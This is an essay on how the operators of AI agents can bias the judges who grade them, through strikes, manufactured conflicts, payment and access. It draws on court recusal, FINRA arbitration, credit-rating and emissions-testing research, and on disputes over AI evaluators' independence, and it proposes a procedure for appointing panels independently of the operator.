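A judge who has publicly criticised the company is a harder case. Criticism isn't a tie, and people who know enough about AI agents to grade them have usually criticised at least one. If the organiser excluded critics, it would lose judges who are willing to give low marks and keep the enthusiasts. But a judge who wrote last month that the submitted agent is a fraud has more or less announced a grade. The organiser could reasonably make prejudgement of the submitted work a ground for exclusion, provided the rule also covers a judge who has called the agent a triumph, although this stretches the idea of a tie. If the critic's employer is suing the company, the lawsuit is enough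 to exclude the judge, and the organiser needn't consider the criticism.

Finally, the operator may say that a judge lacks expertise. This objection is about who belongs in the pool, not about conflict, and the organiser should address it by setting the qualifications before anyone submits an agent. If it turns out after the draw that a judge can't read the programming language the agent works in, the organiser can remove that judge as unqualified. It should then apply the same standard to the two judges the operator didn't mention.

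### What strikes do to the score

An operator that can strike judges doesn't have to give reasons. It could strike the harshest judges from the pool of ten before the organiser draws three at random from the rest.

| Judges struck | Average gain if the operator knows every judge's leniency | Average gain if its estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with actual leniency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
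| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 5.3 | 2.7 |

There is no number of strikes at which removing judges becomes selecting them. The ten judges average zero, so striking strict judges leaves the others lenient by the same total. The two harshest judges are strict by 7.7 and 5.0 points on average. Striking only the harshest leaves the other nine lenient by an average of about 0.9 points. Striking both leaves the other eight lenient by a total of 12.7 points, an average of 1.6. After seven strikes, only the three most lenient judges remain, which is the panel the operator would have chosen freely.

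Excluding judges for conflicts of interest doesn't change the panel's expected leniency if the reason for exclusion is unrelated to leniency. Suppose two of the ten judges have a brother or sister at a rival company and grade like everyone else. Removing them leaves eight judges whose average leniency is still expected to be zero. The panel may turn out stricter or more generous than it would have been, but nobody chose the direction. Some reasons for exclusion will be related to leniency. If the two judges worked for rivals themselves and graded 4 points too strictly, removing them would raise the average by a point. That change corrects a bias that came from the judges' own stake in the result, and the operator can't enlarge it by choosing whom to remove.

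Strikes by an equally well-informed opponent would cancel the gain, as opposing appointments do. But if the opponent doesn't know the judges and strikes at random, the operator still gains 3.0 points from its four strikes, because random strikes among the other six judges don't change their average.

In AI evaluation, an operator can often exclude an evaluator by not inviting it. Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside evaluations typically happen when a frontier company opts in to or commissions them. A company that passes over a strict evaluator gives no reason and leaves no record.

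### Challenges to judges in court

In the courts, recusal is the removal of a judge from a particular case. Virelli's *Recusal in Administrative Adjudication* identifies two purposes that have changed little over the centuries: to give the parties an impartial judge, and to let the public see that judges are impartial. The second purpose matters more in AI evaluation, because most people who rely on the result never meet the panel.

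Section 455 of Title 28 of the US Code requires federal judges to step aside whenever someone might reasonably question their impartiality. It also lists specific grounds, including personal bias, earlier work as a lawyer on the same matter, a close relative's involvement, and a financial interest, however small. Judges normally rule on their own recusal, which is an obvious weakness, but the objecting party neither makes that ruling nor chooses the replacement.

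The parties may waive a general doubt about a judge's impartiality once the judge has disclosed the basis for it, but they may not waive the specific grounds for disqualification. AI panels need a similar restriction, because an operator would willingly waive the conflict of a judge who owns shares in the operator's company.

California also lets a party challenge a judge without proof. Under section 170.6 of its Code of Civil Procedure, a party or its lawyer swears that the judge is prejudiced, without having to give any facts, and another judge takes the case. Each side may do this once. The challenger has no say in the replacement, but doesn't have to cite a listed ground, and nobody examines whether the claim of prejudice is true.

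One challenge is more useful than it seems because a party sees which judge it has drawn before deciding whether to use it. Suppose one judge is drawn from the pool of ten to grade an agent. An operator that knows the pool keeps a generous judge and challenges a strict one, gaining about 2.1 points on average. Frequent litigants can gain more by using their one challenge against the same judge in every case. In *Solberg v. Superior Court* (1977), the California Supreme Court considered such blanket challenges by prosecutors and upheld the statute despite the potential for abuse.

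### Random lists with strikes

FINRA combines a random draw with conflict checks and strikes by the parties. A computer draws names from a roster of about 8,100 arbitrators and leaves out anyone with a known conflict, and staff then look for conflicts the computer missed. For a customer's case before three arbitrators, FINRA sends the parties three lists: ten possible chairs, 15 other arbitrators from outside the industry, and ten with industry ties. FINRA's *12403. Cases with Three Arbitrators* lets each party strike up to four names from the first list, six from the second and all ten from the third "for any reason". The parties rank the names they haven't struck, and FINRA appoints the available arbitrator with the best combined rank on each list.

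Customers and brokerages have the same number of strikes, unless one side includes several parties with separate lawyers. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, examined whether both sides benefit equally from the strikes. Using 4,699 disputes between customers and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019, they estimated how much of a claim each arbitrator tends to award, allowing for the allegations, the financial product, the adviser's record, the place and the year. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 on the median claim of $240,000.

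Adding the arbitrators' identities let the researchers explain 55% of the variation in awards, up from 19%. Much of that rise is noise, since the figure still reached 37% in a placebo test that assigned arbitrators to cases at random. The estimate of 14 percentage points already allows for such noise.

For 536 of the cases, Egan and colleagues also had the random lists that the parties had struck names from. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be appointed than arbitrators on the same list who gave above-average awards. This comparison is convincing because it holds the case constant. If both sides struck equally well, a reputation for low awards wouldn't help an arbitrator get the case. Expertise on the customer's side reduced the gap. Customers whose lawyers belonged to PIABA got arbitrators whose typical awards were about 8 percentage points higher than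 those of arbitrators for customers without a lawyer.

A rule change provides more direct evidence about strikes. Until 2007 the parties could strike as many names as they liked, so a firm with good records on arbitrators could come close to the seven strikes in the table. The new rule then limited the parties to four strikes per list, and the firms' advantage fell by more than half.

Strikes can also influence arbitrators who are never struck. Arbitrators earn fees only when the parties leave them on the list, so each has a reason to be slightly friendlier to the better-informed side than the next arbitrator. This competition pushes arbitrators towards the middle when both sides are well informed, but shifts the whole roster in one side's favour when only that side is. Egan and colleagues estimate that choosing arbitrators without input from the parties would raise awards by 8 percentage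 points, or about $60,000 on average. They attribute roughly 60% of this increase to striking and 40% to the change in the roster.

Those last figures are less certain than the finding about who gets appointed. They come from a model that assumes customers know nothing about arbitrators, and they depend on how willing arbitrators are to compromise their sense of fairness for fees. But the assumption about customers fits AI evaluation well, because an operator allowed to strike graders would face no opponent.

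Better procedures exist when both parties know the candidates. Geoffroy de Clippel, Kfir Eliaz and Brian Knight studied this situation in *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (2014), using game theory and laboratory experiments. They found that when both sides strike and rank candidates simultaneously, each may gain by misstating its preferences. In their alternative, one party shortlists about half of the candidates and the other chooses from the shortlist. Because the first party has to anticipate that choice, it is encouraged to list people both can accept. This procedure performed better in their experiments, but it would be a poor model for an AI panel, which has no opposing party to write the shortlist. If the organiser used a random shortlist of five instead, the operator could choose the most lenient candidate and gain 5.8 points from a single judge.

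FINRA is moving towards giving parties more control. When strikes leave too few names, FINRA has been able to fill the seat at random, and the parties can object only for cause. Such appointments are rare, with FINRA counting 342 out of 30,395 in cases filed and closed from 2020 to 2025. Parties still dislike them, and in August 2026 FINRA proposed sending the parties a new list to strike and rank instead. It argues that this will protect investors by giving them more say. The findings on informed firms suggest that the extra say would help brokerages more than unrepresented customers, though the small number of cases limits the harm.

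### Cases without a real opponent

FINRA does the opposite in a type of case that closely resembles AI evaluation. A broker can ask arbitrators to erase a customer's complaint from the public record by filing a claim against the firm where the broker worked at the time. The firm often has little reason to resist, so nobody argues for keeping the complaint on the record. The SEC (2023), the securities regulator, approved special rules for these requests. A computer draws three experienced arbitrators at random, and the broker and the firm can't strike any of them or agree to remove one. They may still challenge an arbitrator for cause, and the computer draws any replacement.

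FINRA reasoned that opposing parties normally limit each other's influence over the panel, whereas a broker and a friendly firm could work together to shape it. The SEC also approved a rule that stops brokers from trying again with another panel. If a broker withdraws the request after seeing the arbitrators, the panel must deny it "with prejudice", which means the broker can't file it again. The organiser of an AI evaluation could adapt this rule by publishing a withdrawn submission as a failed one.

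These rules pass all four tests and still guard against conflicts of interest. The drawback is that the parties must accept an arbitrator they distrust if that arbitrator has no conflict, and FINRA was willing to allow this only where there was no real opponent.

### An alleged secret exclusion

The dispute between Brian Leggett and Wells Fargo shows how much trouble an unrecorded exclusion can cause, even when nobody proves wrongdoing. Leggett, a customer claiming more than $1.1 million in losses, lost his FINRA arbitration in 2019. The arbitrators also ordered him to pay the bank tens of thousands of dollars in fees and costs, according to Financial Planning's *Arbitration 'fraud' verdict against Wells Fargo tossed*. He asked a Georgia court to set the award aside.

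In January 2022 Judge Belinda Edwards found that Wells Fargo and its lawyer had manipulated the selection of arbitrators. Padalka (2022), in *Wells wins appeal of FINRA arbitration collusion ruling*, describes her decision as resting on a secret agreement between the lawyer and FINRA. FINRA allegedly agreed to keep the arbitrators from one of the lawyer's earlier cases off the lists in his later ones. Such an agreement would have been a standing strike that the other side couldn't see or answer.

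The Georgia Court of Appeals reversed her decision 3–0 that August. It held that nothing indicated the bank had manipulated the pool, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wells Fargo Wins Appeal in FINRA Arb Case* (2022). FINRA had meanwhile hired an outside reviewer of its own choosing. That reviewer did not believe the process was rigged either, according to Burr & Forman's *Georgia Appellate Court Rejects Panel Manipulation Claims, Reverses Vacatur* (2022). The SEC approved rule changes that partly followed the reviewer's recommendations (*Order Granting Approval of a Proposed Rule Change*, 2023).

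The case is therefore not evidence that the bank picked its panel, but it does support keeping a written record of every removal, with the grounds, the facts and the name of the person who decided. If there had been a secret deal, such a record would have exposed it or shown a gap, and an innocent organiser could have used the record to defend itself.

### Reviewers whom authors suggest or exclude

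Many scientific journals let authors suggest reviewers for a paper or ask the editor to avoid certain people. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2006) studied suggestions at ten biomedical journals, using 788 reviews of 329 papers. Editors chose reviewers as usual, and the journals' staff then obtained extra reviews from people the authors had named. The two groups wrote reviews of similar quality, but the authors' nominees were more likely to recommend acceptance. Both groups reviewed the same papers, so the nominees weren't more favourable because they had better papers to review. The similar quality of the reviews suggests that an organiser can't detect a lenient judge by checking whether the written assessment is competent.

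The evidence on exclusion is weaker. Lowell Goldsmith and colleagues (2006) found that papers submitted to the *Journal of Investigative Dermatology* had about twice the odds of acceptance when their authors had asked to exclude reviewers. Experienced authors with stronger papers may ask more often, so the requests may have caused only part of the difference or none of it. Authors can also have good reasons to ask, since a competitor who reads a paper early might delay it or copy the idea. Journals could separate these requests from attempts to avoid a critical reviewer by requiring a listed reason, which would bring their practice closer to exclusion for conflict.

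### Manufactured conflicts

An operator that can't strike a strict evaluator may be able to create a conflict instead. For example, it could hire an evaluation firm known for low grades to do something unrelated, such as training its security staff. The firm would then earn money from the operator and have to step aside when the organiser draws its name. This removal passes every test, because the ground is on the list, the contract proves it, the organiser decides, and a random draw fills the seat. But hiring the two strictest firms in a pool of ten has the same 1.6-point effect as striking them. AI evaluation is especially exposed to this because there are only a few dozen evaluators, and many would welcome the work.

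Litigants have tried to get a judge disqualified by hiring the judge's relative as their lawyer. In *McCuin v. Texas Power & Light* (1983), a federal appeals court held that a party may not bring in a lawyer solely or primarily to disqualify the judge. In *In re BellSouth* (2003), the company had hired a nephew of the trial judge. The district court disqualified the nephew instead of the judge, and an appeals court declined to intervene.

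That remedy is harder to copy in AI evaluation. A court can undo the new tie by dismissing the lawyer, but an evaluator that has already taken the operator's money still has a conflict. Keeping that evaluator on the panel would be no better, because it might now grade generously.

It is better to prevent these conflicts than to deal with them afterwards. Evaluators could agree, on joining the pool, to take no other work from companies that submit agents to it, and to report any offers. The organiser could also discourage late contracts by postponing the operator's evaluation until the conflict has expired. That removes the benefit of hiring the firm without requiring anyone to prove a motive. It would also delay honest operators that need security training, so the organiser should publish the list of evaluators early enough for operators to hire someone else. The organiser could also publish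 how many judges each operator's contracts have removed, and how those judges had graded in the past. One exclusion proves little, but an operator whose contracts keep removing the strictest graders should have to explain why.

### Hostile judges without a conflict

Operators have reason to worry about a judge who dislikes them but has no job, shares or lawsuit that would count as a conflict under these rules. Virelli notes a similar gap in the general ethics rules for American government officials, which concentrate on money and relationships and don't directly address personal animus or prejudgement. An organiser can add proven hostility to its grounds for exclusion, with a standard of proof like FINRA's. A threat against the company or a public promise to fail its agent would qualify, but a record of low grades would not.

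Some hostile judges are more discreet and will not appear on any list. The organiser can still limit their effect on the result by using the median score. If two judges award 60 and a hostile one awards 0, the average falls to 40 but the median stays at 60. The median does little to correct for a judge who is merely strict, as the worked example showed for lenient ones, but it works well against sabotage. Requiring written reasons also helps, because a judge who wants to mark the agent down has to cite something in the log.

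A failed objection can make matters worse if the judge hears about it. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 25-16* (2025) announces amended rules for motions to remove an arbitrator who has been told of a party's challenge. The amended rules apply to motions filed from 26 January 2026. The organiser of an AI evaluation can avoid much of the problem by handling objections before the judges start work and not telling them who objected.

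Even so, an operator will occasionally draw a harsh panel and get a lower grade than it deserves, but random appointment makes a generous panel equally likely. If the operator had strikes, it could remove only the harsh graders, so its grades would tend to be too high and would mislead the people who rely on them.

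## How payment and access give operators a hold over graders

A grader can have a reason to please the operator even if the operator asks for nothing. Suppose the organiser refuses all requests for particular graders and draws three at random. One of them runs a small testing firm that the operator might hire next year. Even if nobody mentions this, the grader knows that giving the operator a 70 instead of a 55 could improve the firm's chances of getting a contract.

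Conflict-of-interest rules catch only part of this, because an organiser can look up a judge's existing contracts but not the ones the judge hopes for. Many people who test AI agents for a living would like to work for the companies that build them. The earlier examples treated each judge's leniency as fixed, so drawing judges at random kept the panel unbiased on average. If the prospect of work makes the whole pool 3 points more generous, a random panel will be 3 points too generous as well. Comparing the judges with one another would not reveal the shift, because the organiser would be measuring leniency against the pool's average, which has also moved.

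### When reputation restrains a grader

Leniency is also risky for the grader, because other clients may stop trusting its results if the agent later fails badly and people conclude that the grader should have noticed the fault. This risk is more likely to keep the grader honest if it expects to lose more from being caught wrong than from the future work a strict grade would endanger.

Let B be the profit a grader expects from all its future work and s the share of it that comes from this operator. Let d be the fall in the chance of keeping that share if the grade is strict, and q the chance that somebody exposes a lenient grade. If exposure would cost the grader all its future work, leniency pays when

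d × s × B > q × B, or more simply, q < d × s

For example, a testing firm might expect $10 million in future profit, half of it from one operator, and a strict grade might cut the chance of keeping that half from 90% to 60%. Strictness would then cost the firm $1.5 million on average. If exposure would cost it the full $10 million, leniency pays unless the chance of exposure is above 15%. The real chance may well be lower, because the agent has to fail in public, someone has to trace the failure to a fault the test should have caught, and the grader has to be unable to pass it off as bad luck. If those steps have probabilities of 20%, 50% and 50%, the chance of exposure is only 5%.

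Delay weakens the restraint further. If exposure came after ten years, the firm would keep its profits until then. Assuming steady profits and an interest rate of 10%, exposure would cost it about $3.9 million in today's money, and leniency would pay unless the chance of exposure was above 39%. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl writes that credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash faced penalties for poor ratings that were a decade or so away and never large enough to threaten their survival, whereas an agency that turned down business would have lost market share at once.

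A grader that is exposed may also lose much less than all its work. Scholl notes that an accounting firm for FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000, and that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because they fear having too few left. But the loss of its reputation did destroy Arthur Andersen, whose clients left after the collapse of Enron, the energy company it audited.

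Payment can push scores up even though many graders would refuse to adjust a result for money. If clients leave strict firms and stay with generous ones, the strict firms shrink, and after some years the generous ones do most of the grading, even if nobody in them ever decided to inflate a score.

### Issuers who pay for their own credit ratings

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade bonds by the risk that investors won't get their money back. The issuer, which sells the bonds, normally pays for the rating. This market is useful evidence for AI evaluation because researchers can later check the grades against which bonds defaulted.

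Ratings can come out too high even if every agency is honest. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models an issuer that sees several ratings and discloses only the most favourable. The issuer gains little from shopping around when an asset is simple, because the agencies' ratings are similar, but gains more when the asset is complex enough for the ratings to differ. In the earlier worked example, the more generous of two graders is on average 0.6 points too high if graders' leniency has a standard deviation of 1 point, and 2.8 points too high if the standard deviation is 5. Long, open-ended agent tasks are more like complex assets, because careful judges disagree on them.

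In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) allow the agencies to be dishonest as well. In their model, an agency posts its fee, studies an investment and receives an imperfect signal of whether it is good or bad. It then offers the issuer a rating. The issuer pays only if it decides to publish the rating, as was typical in practice, and it never buys a bad rating because that would put investors off. An agency therefore earns its fee only by offering a good rating. If it offers one despite a bad signal and the investment defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on.

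The agency inflates the rating when

fee > e × p × R

where e is the chance that the signal is right, p is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and R is the future profit the agency would lose with its reputation. Suppose the signal is right 90% of the time and bad investments default 20% of the time. An agency that hides a bad signal then has an 18% chance of exposure, and its reputation must be worth at least 5.6 times the fee to keep it honest. Even that is optimistic, because Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied. They call this assumption somewhat extreme, and it would be more so for AI agents, whose failures have many possible causes.

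In Bolton and colleagues' model, some investors take ratings at face value, while others understand the agency's motives and discount its ratings. An inflated rating fools only the trusting investors, so an issuer will pay more for it when there are more of them. The paper concludes that inflation is most likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and failures that could damage a reputation are rarer. More accurate analysis may not reduce inflation, because it makes a good rating more valuable to the issuer, which tempts the agency to inflate, even though it also makes an inflated rating more likely to be exposed.

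Competition between honest agencies can make investors worse off in this model, because an issuer with one good and one bad rating will publish only the good one. Two honest agencies are still better than a single agency that inflates its ratings. The problem disappears if every issuer has to buy a rating from both, since neither agency's fee then depends on what it finds. For AI panels, this supports fixing the number of graders in advance and paying all of them whatever they conclude.

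Several studies that Bolton and colleagues review suggest that valuable customers get better treatment. Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan found that agencies rated structured products (investments assembled from pools of loans) more favourably when they came from large issuers. Oliver Faltin-Traeger found that repeat issuers were more likely to stay with an agency that had given them a favourable early rating. A few customers also dominated the market. In one sample of deals backed by subprime mortgages, the Securities and Exchange Commission found that 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. High values of s and d in the earlier formula are therefore realistic.

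These patterns could arise because issuers shopped among honest ratings or because agencies adjusted their ratings to win business, which researchers call catering. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) compares the two explanations using collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a bundle of debts divided into slices, or tranches, that differ in who gets repaid first.

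Griffin and colleagues found that tranches rated AAA, the top grade, by both Moody's and S&P were more likely to default than tranches with one AAA rating, even though investors paid a premium for two ratings. If issuers were only shopping among honest agencies, the tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer, because an issuer that showed only one rating might have hidden a worse one.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* also finds that agencies raised ratings beyond what their own models supported when their competitor used more lenient assumptions. The adjustments and the agencies' disagreements at the time of sale predicted later downgrades, so the adjustments probably didn't come from better information about the tranches.

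Investors may have insisted on a second rating for riskier deals, so the default rates alone are not conclusive. Other research on structured products found that agencies were more likely to downgrade tranches with a single rating, as would be expected if issuers shopped for ratings. The upward adjustments are better evidence of catering, because they concern what an agency did with its own model. Both practices could easily have happened together. An AI evaluation organiser can prevent shopping by appointing graders at random and publishing every result, but graders may still cater to an operator that has other work to offer.

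### Emissions tests and customers who want a pass

A driver wants their car to pass its emissions test and may go to another garage next time if it fails. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) used 28 million tests from more than 11,000 facilities to examine how competition for such customers affects the tests. It found that facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The second finding is a direct observation of d, the business that a strict grade puts at risk.

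Cars differ from place to place, which might partly explain an association between competition and pass rates. But other evidence suggests that inspectors manipulate results. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that the number of emissions results dropped suddenly at the legal limit. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Owners are unlikely to have repaired so many cars that quickly.

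No single driver matters much to a testing facility, so s is tiny for each customer. Leniency can still be profitable if q, the chance of exposure, is also tiny. Dirty exhaust harms strangers a little at a time, and nobody can trace that harm to one lenient inspector. Harm could be just as hard to trace if an AI agent makes slightly more errors than its grade implies and those errors are spread across thousands of users.

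The research also suggests a risk in fixing graders' fees. Bennett and colleagues argue that competition is especially likely to encourage violations when firms can't compete freely on price. For example, a garage that isn't allowed to charge less can still attract customers by offering an easier test.

### What AI evaluators depend on

METR said it took no payment from OpenAI for its assessment of the Hugging Face incident, according to CNBC (2026). It could afford to refuse payment because it had donors. In August 2026 METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Other evaluators sell their services. Anthropic pays Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, directly because it considers the work important and urgent, but says that in the long run the money should come from pooled or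 government sources. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds industry-specific tests, raised $40 million in August and had grown from eight employees to about 30 during the year.

Operators can influence evaluators through the prospect of future work as well as through past payment. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor also has to ask whether an unfavourable report will lose it business. A frontier evaluator has few other potential clients, so losing one may be serious. If an operator supplies all of an evaluator's work and a strict report cuts the chance of keeping that work by 30 percentage points, leniency makes financial sense unless the chance of exposure exceeds 30%.

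An evaluator that takes no fees still needs the operator's permission to study its internal systems, and its donors may lose interest if it has nothing new to report. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". She asked what they were holding back to keep their access and contracts.

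Her account is second-hand and doesn't name the evaluators, so it can't show how common the problem is or whether anyone changed a finding. But it suggests that some evaluators feel the pressure. They might leave out an awkward test or describe a failure in milder words, which would be harder to detect than a raised score.

Individual staff may have interests that their organisation doesn't share, even at a nonprofit that refuses developers' money. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some assessors will come from AI companies and own shares they can't sell for a certain period. Others may hope to work for a company they are assessing. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands of people, so the companies under evaluation are among the most obvious next employers for an evaluator's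 staff.

The operator may also control what readers learn, and the contracts described earlier vary widely on this. According to an opinion column in Financial Express, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that evaluators should publish key findings without the company's editorial control, and OpenAI has called for editorial independence. The contract matters more than the stated principle because it determines who has the final say when the operator and the grader disagree over a sentence.

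Control over publication also weakens the evaluator's reason to be strict. If the public never sees a harsh finding, the evaluator risks annoying the operator and gains no reputation for honesty. A lenient finding is less likely to embarrass the evaluator later if it stays secret.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company depend on its employees to explain systems and point them to the right records. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak said they believed their communication with outside evaluators was a reason for the dismissals. OpenAI disputes this.

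Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job." He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

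Balesni gave a similar account of his exit call. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI says that all three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it didn't dismiss anyone for raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* cites a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. The company's statements in these reports don't identify the information or explain what the researchers did with it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable confidentiality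 rule or punished people for being too open with evaluators.

The dismissals could affect evaluations even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who isn't sure what they are allowed to share may tell an evaluator very little, to be safe. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership that their former colleagues had become afraid, and asked the company to keep supporting open discussion between its researchers and outside ones. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the affair as a reason to work less with METR. That had not happened by November, when OpenAI named METR as one of its four embedded assessors.

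A company can reduce the uncertainty without giving up its secrets by listing in writing what information employees may give an evaluator, naming a person to rule on doubtful cases, and promising not to discipline anyone who follows that person's ruling. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel through which assessors can report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. Employees who work with assessors would need access to it too.

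### Remedies and the pressure each removes

An operator can put pressure on a grader through contracts, access, jobs or publication, and most remedies deal with only one of these.

| Remedy | Fees and contracts | Access | Jobs and shares | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee pool that also chooses the grader | Removes the pressure for evaluation work | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Fixed fee paid in advance | Separates this fee from this result | No effect | No effect | No effect |
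| Revenue cap | Reduces dependence on one operator | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Cooling-off period | No effect | No effect | Delays the reward of a job | No effect |
| Guaranteed access | No effect | Removes the fear of exclusion | No effect | No effect |
| Editorial control for the grader | No effect | No effect | No effect | Removes the operator's veto |
| Mandatory insurance | Gives the insurer a reason to be strict | No effect | No effect | No effect |

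A fee pool collects money from all operators and pays graders from a common fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading AI company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. With spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, that came to roughly $10 million to $50 million each. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would select the assessors as well as pay them. If the operator still chose the grader and the fund only paid the bill, the grader would have the same reason to please the operator.

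The companies could put pressure on the fund. If five of them contributed equally, one that disliked a report could threaten to withdraw a fifth of the budget. Compulsory contributions set by a formula would prevent this, but Koivula and Tlaie's proposal begins with voluntary founders brought together by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association. Pooled funding also can't remove commercial ties outside evaluation. A consulting firm could receive its evaluation fee from the fund and still hope to sell the operator something else.

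A grader on a fixed fee earns the same amount whatever the result. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, persuaded the three main credit rating agencies to charge issuers before analysing a product. Bolton and colleagues calculate that, in their model, such upfront fees would stop agencies from inflating ratings but wouldn't stop issuers from hiding bad ones. The researchers would therefore also require agencies to disclose every rating an issuer had paid for.

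An agency that has already been paid may do as little work as possible. In the model, it would choose a signal no better than a coin toss, so someone has to check the quality of its work. According to the emissions research, graders who can't compete on price may compete on leniency instead, so a fixed fee is safest when the operator doesn't choose who receives it. An experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, combined fixed fees with random assignment and independent checks. The next section describes its results.

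A revenue cap limits how much of a grader's income may come from one operator. With a cap of 15% and the same 30-point loss from a strict grade, leniency is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 4.5%, compared with 30% for a grader with a single client. But a grader under such a cap needs at least seven clients, and frontier AI may not have seven companies that would hire it. Large consulting firms could meet the cap easily because most of their income comes from other industries. Small specialists, whose expertise the panel often requires, would need donations or would have to close.

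Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between developers and evaluators. Brundage and colleagues recommend them in both directions, since evaluators may go easy on former or future colleagues. But in such a small field, a strict rule would reduce the supply of qualified graders while demand for them is rising. A wait also delays the reward of a job with a developer but doesn't remove it. At an annual interest rate of 10%, a job that starts in two years is still worth 83% of the same job today.

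Shares that a former employee still owns remain a ground for exclusion even after a waiting period, unless the company allows their sale.

Guaranteed access addresses Bauer-Kahan's complaint more directly than any change to fees. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging companies to give evaluation groups the same access as their own safety employees. If the contract fixes the access in advance and the operator can't withdraw it after a bad report, the evaluator has less reason to soften its criticism. Admitting several groups also makes it riskier for one of them to leave out a serious fault, because another may report it.

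Companies can fairly object to guaranteed access because every extra person with access could leak customer data or help someone steal a model. An independent decision-maker could remove individuals for a proven security breach, on the same principles used to exclude people for conflicts of interest. A legal guarantee also can't make operators cooperate willingly. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement. An operator might provide every login the contract lists but leave the evaluator to work out which of ten thousand documents matter.

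Editorial control lets the grader decide what to publish. The usual objection is that some findings, such as a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards, would help attackers. The column in Financial Express accepts this but distinguishes protecting technical details from protecting a company from embarrassment. It proposes letting companies correct errors and identify security risks, while an independent reviewer with security expertise decides what to leave out. The public version would still record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any cuts and any material disagreement. This guards against a company veto, but an evaluator that fears losing its next contract may censor itself before the reviewer sees a draft.

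AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises plans for independent verification organisations because developers would typically select and pay the body that certifies them. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that the insurer, rather than the public, pays if it underestimates the risk. Suppose an insurer charges a developer $10 million a year to cover a risk that will lead to an average of $30 million a year in claims. The developer has found a lenient assessor, but the insurer loses an average of $20 million a year, whereas a paid auditor that made the same mistake would keep its fee.

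Insurance works best when claims are frequent enough to correct a bad estimate. If a disaster happens once in fifty years, a careless insurer may collect premiums for decades and look more competitive than a careful one. Reputation has the same weakness when consequences are delayed. An insurer also can't lose more than it owns, so one with $2 billion in capital has the same amount at stake whether an accident causes $3 billion or $300 billion in damage. Koivula and Tlaie warn that potential AI risks are harder to insure than car accidents because they are global and systemic, and that insurance needs clear liability laws to work.

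Liability insurance also covers only harm for which someone can claim compensation. An insurer might examine closely whether a coding agent could destroy a customer's database, but it would have little reason to care whether the agent's work deserved a score of 60 or 65. For ordinary quality grades, an organiser would still have to arrange the graders' pay and access so that the operator can't reward a generous result.

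## Appointing the panel without the operator

An operator that can't reward generous grades still gains by choosing the graders. An organiser can appoint a panel without the operator's help by following nine steps, each of which prevents a problem that a random draw alone would allow.

1. Publish the qualifications and the pool. The organiser decides what a judge must know, admits everyone who qualifies and names them before it accepts any agents. It then can't write a requirement to suit one operator.
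2. Freeze the agent. The operator hands over the exact model version, instructions and harness. The organiser records a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. This stops the operator from tailoring the agent to its judges or replacing it halfway through. If the model runs only on the operator's own servers, the organiser can repeat a few tasks later on the product customers buy.
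3. Collect declarations of interest. Every judge in the pool lists ties to the operator and its rivals, and the operator lists its ties to every judge. Because the form covers the whole pool, the operator can't report only the strict judges' ties.
4. Rule on exclusions. Someone other than the operator applies the published grounds, in writing, before the draw. Nobody yet knows which judges will get seats, so there is less to gain by bending a ruling.
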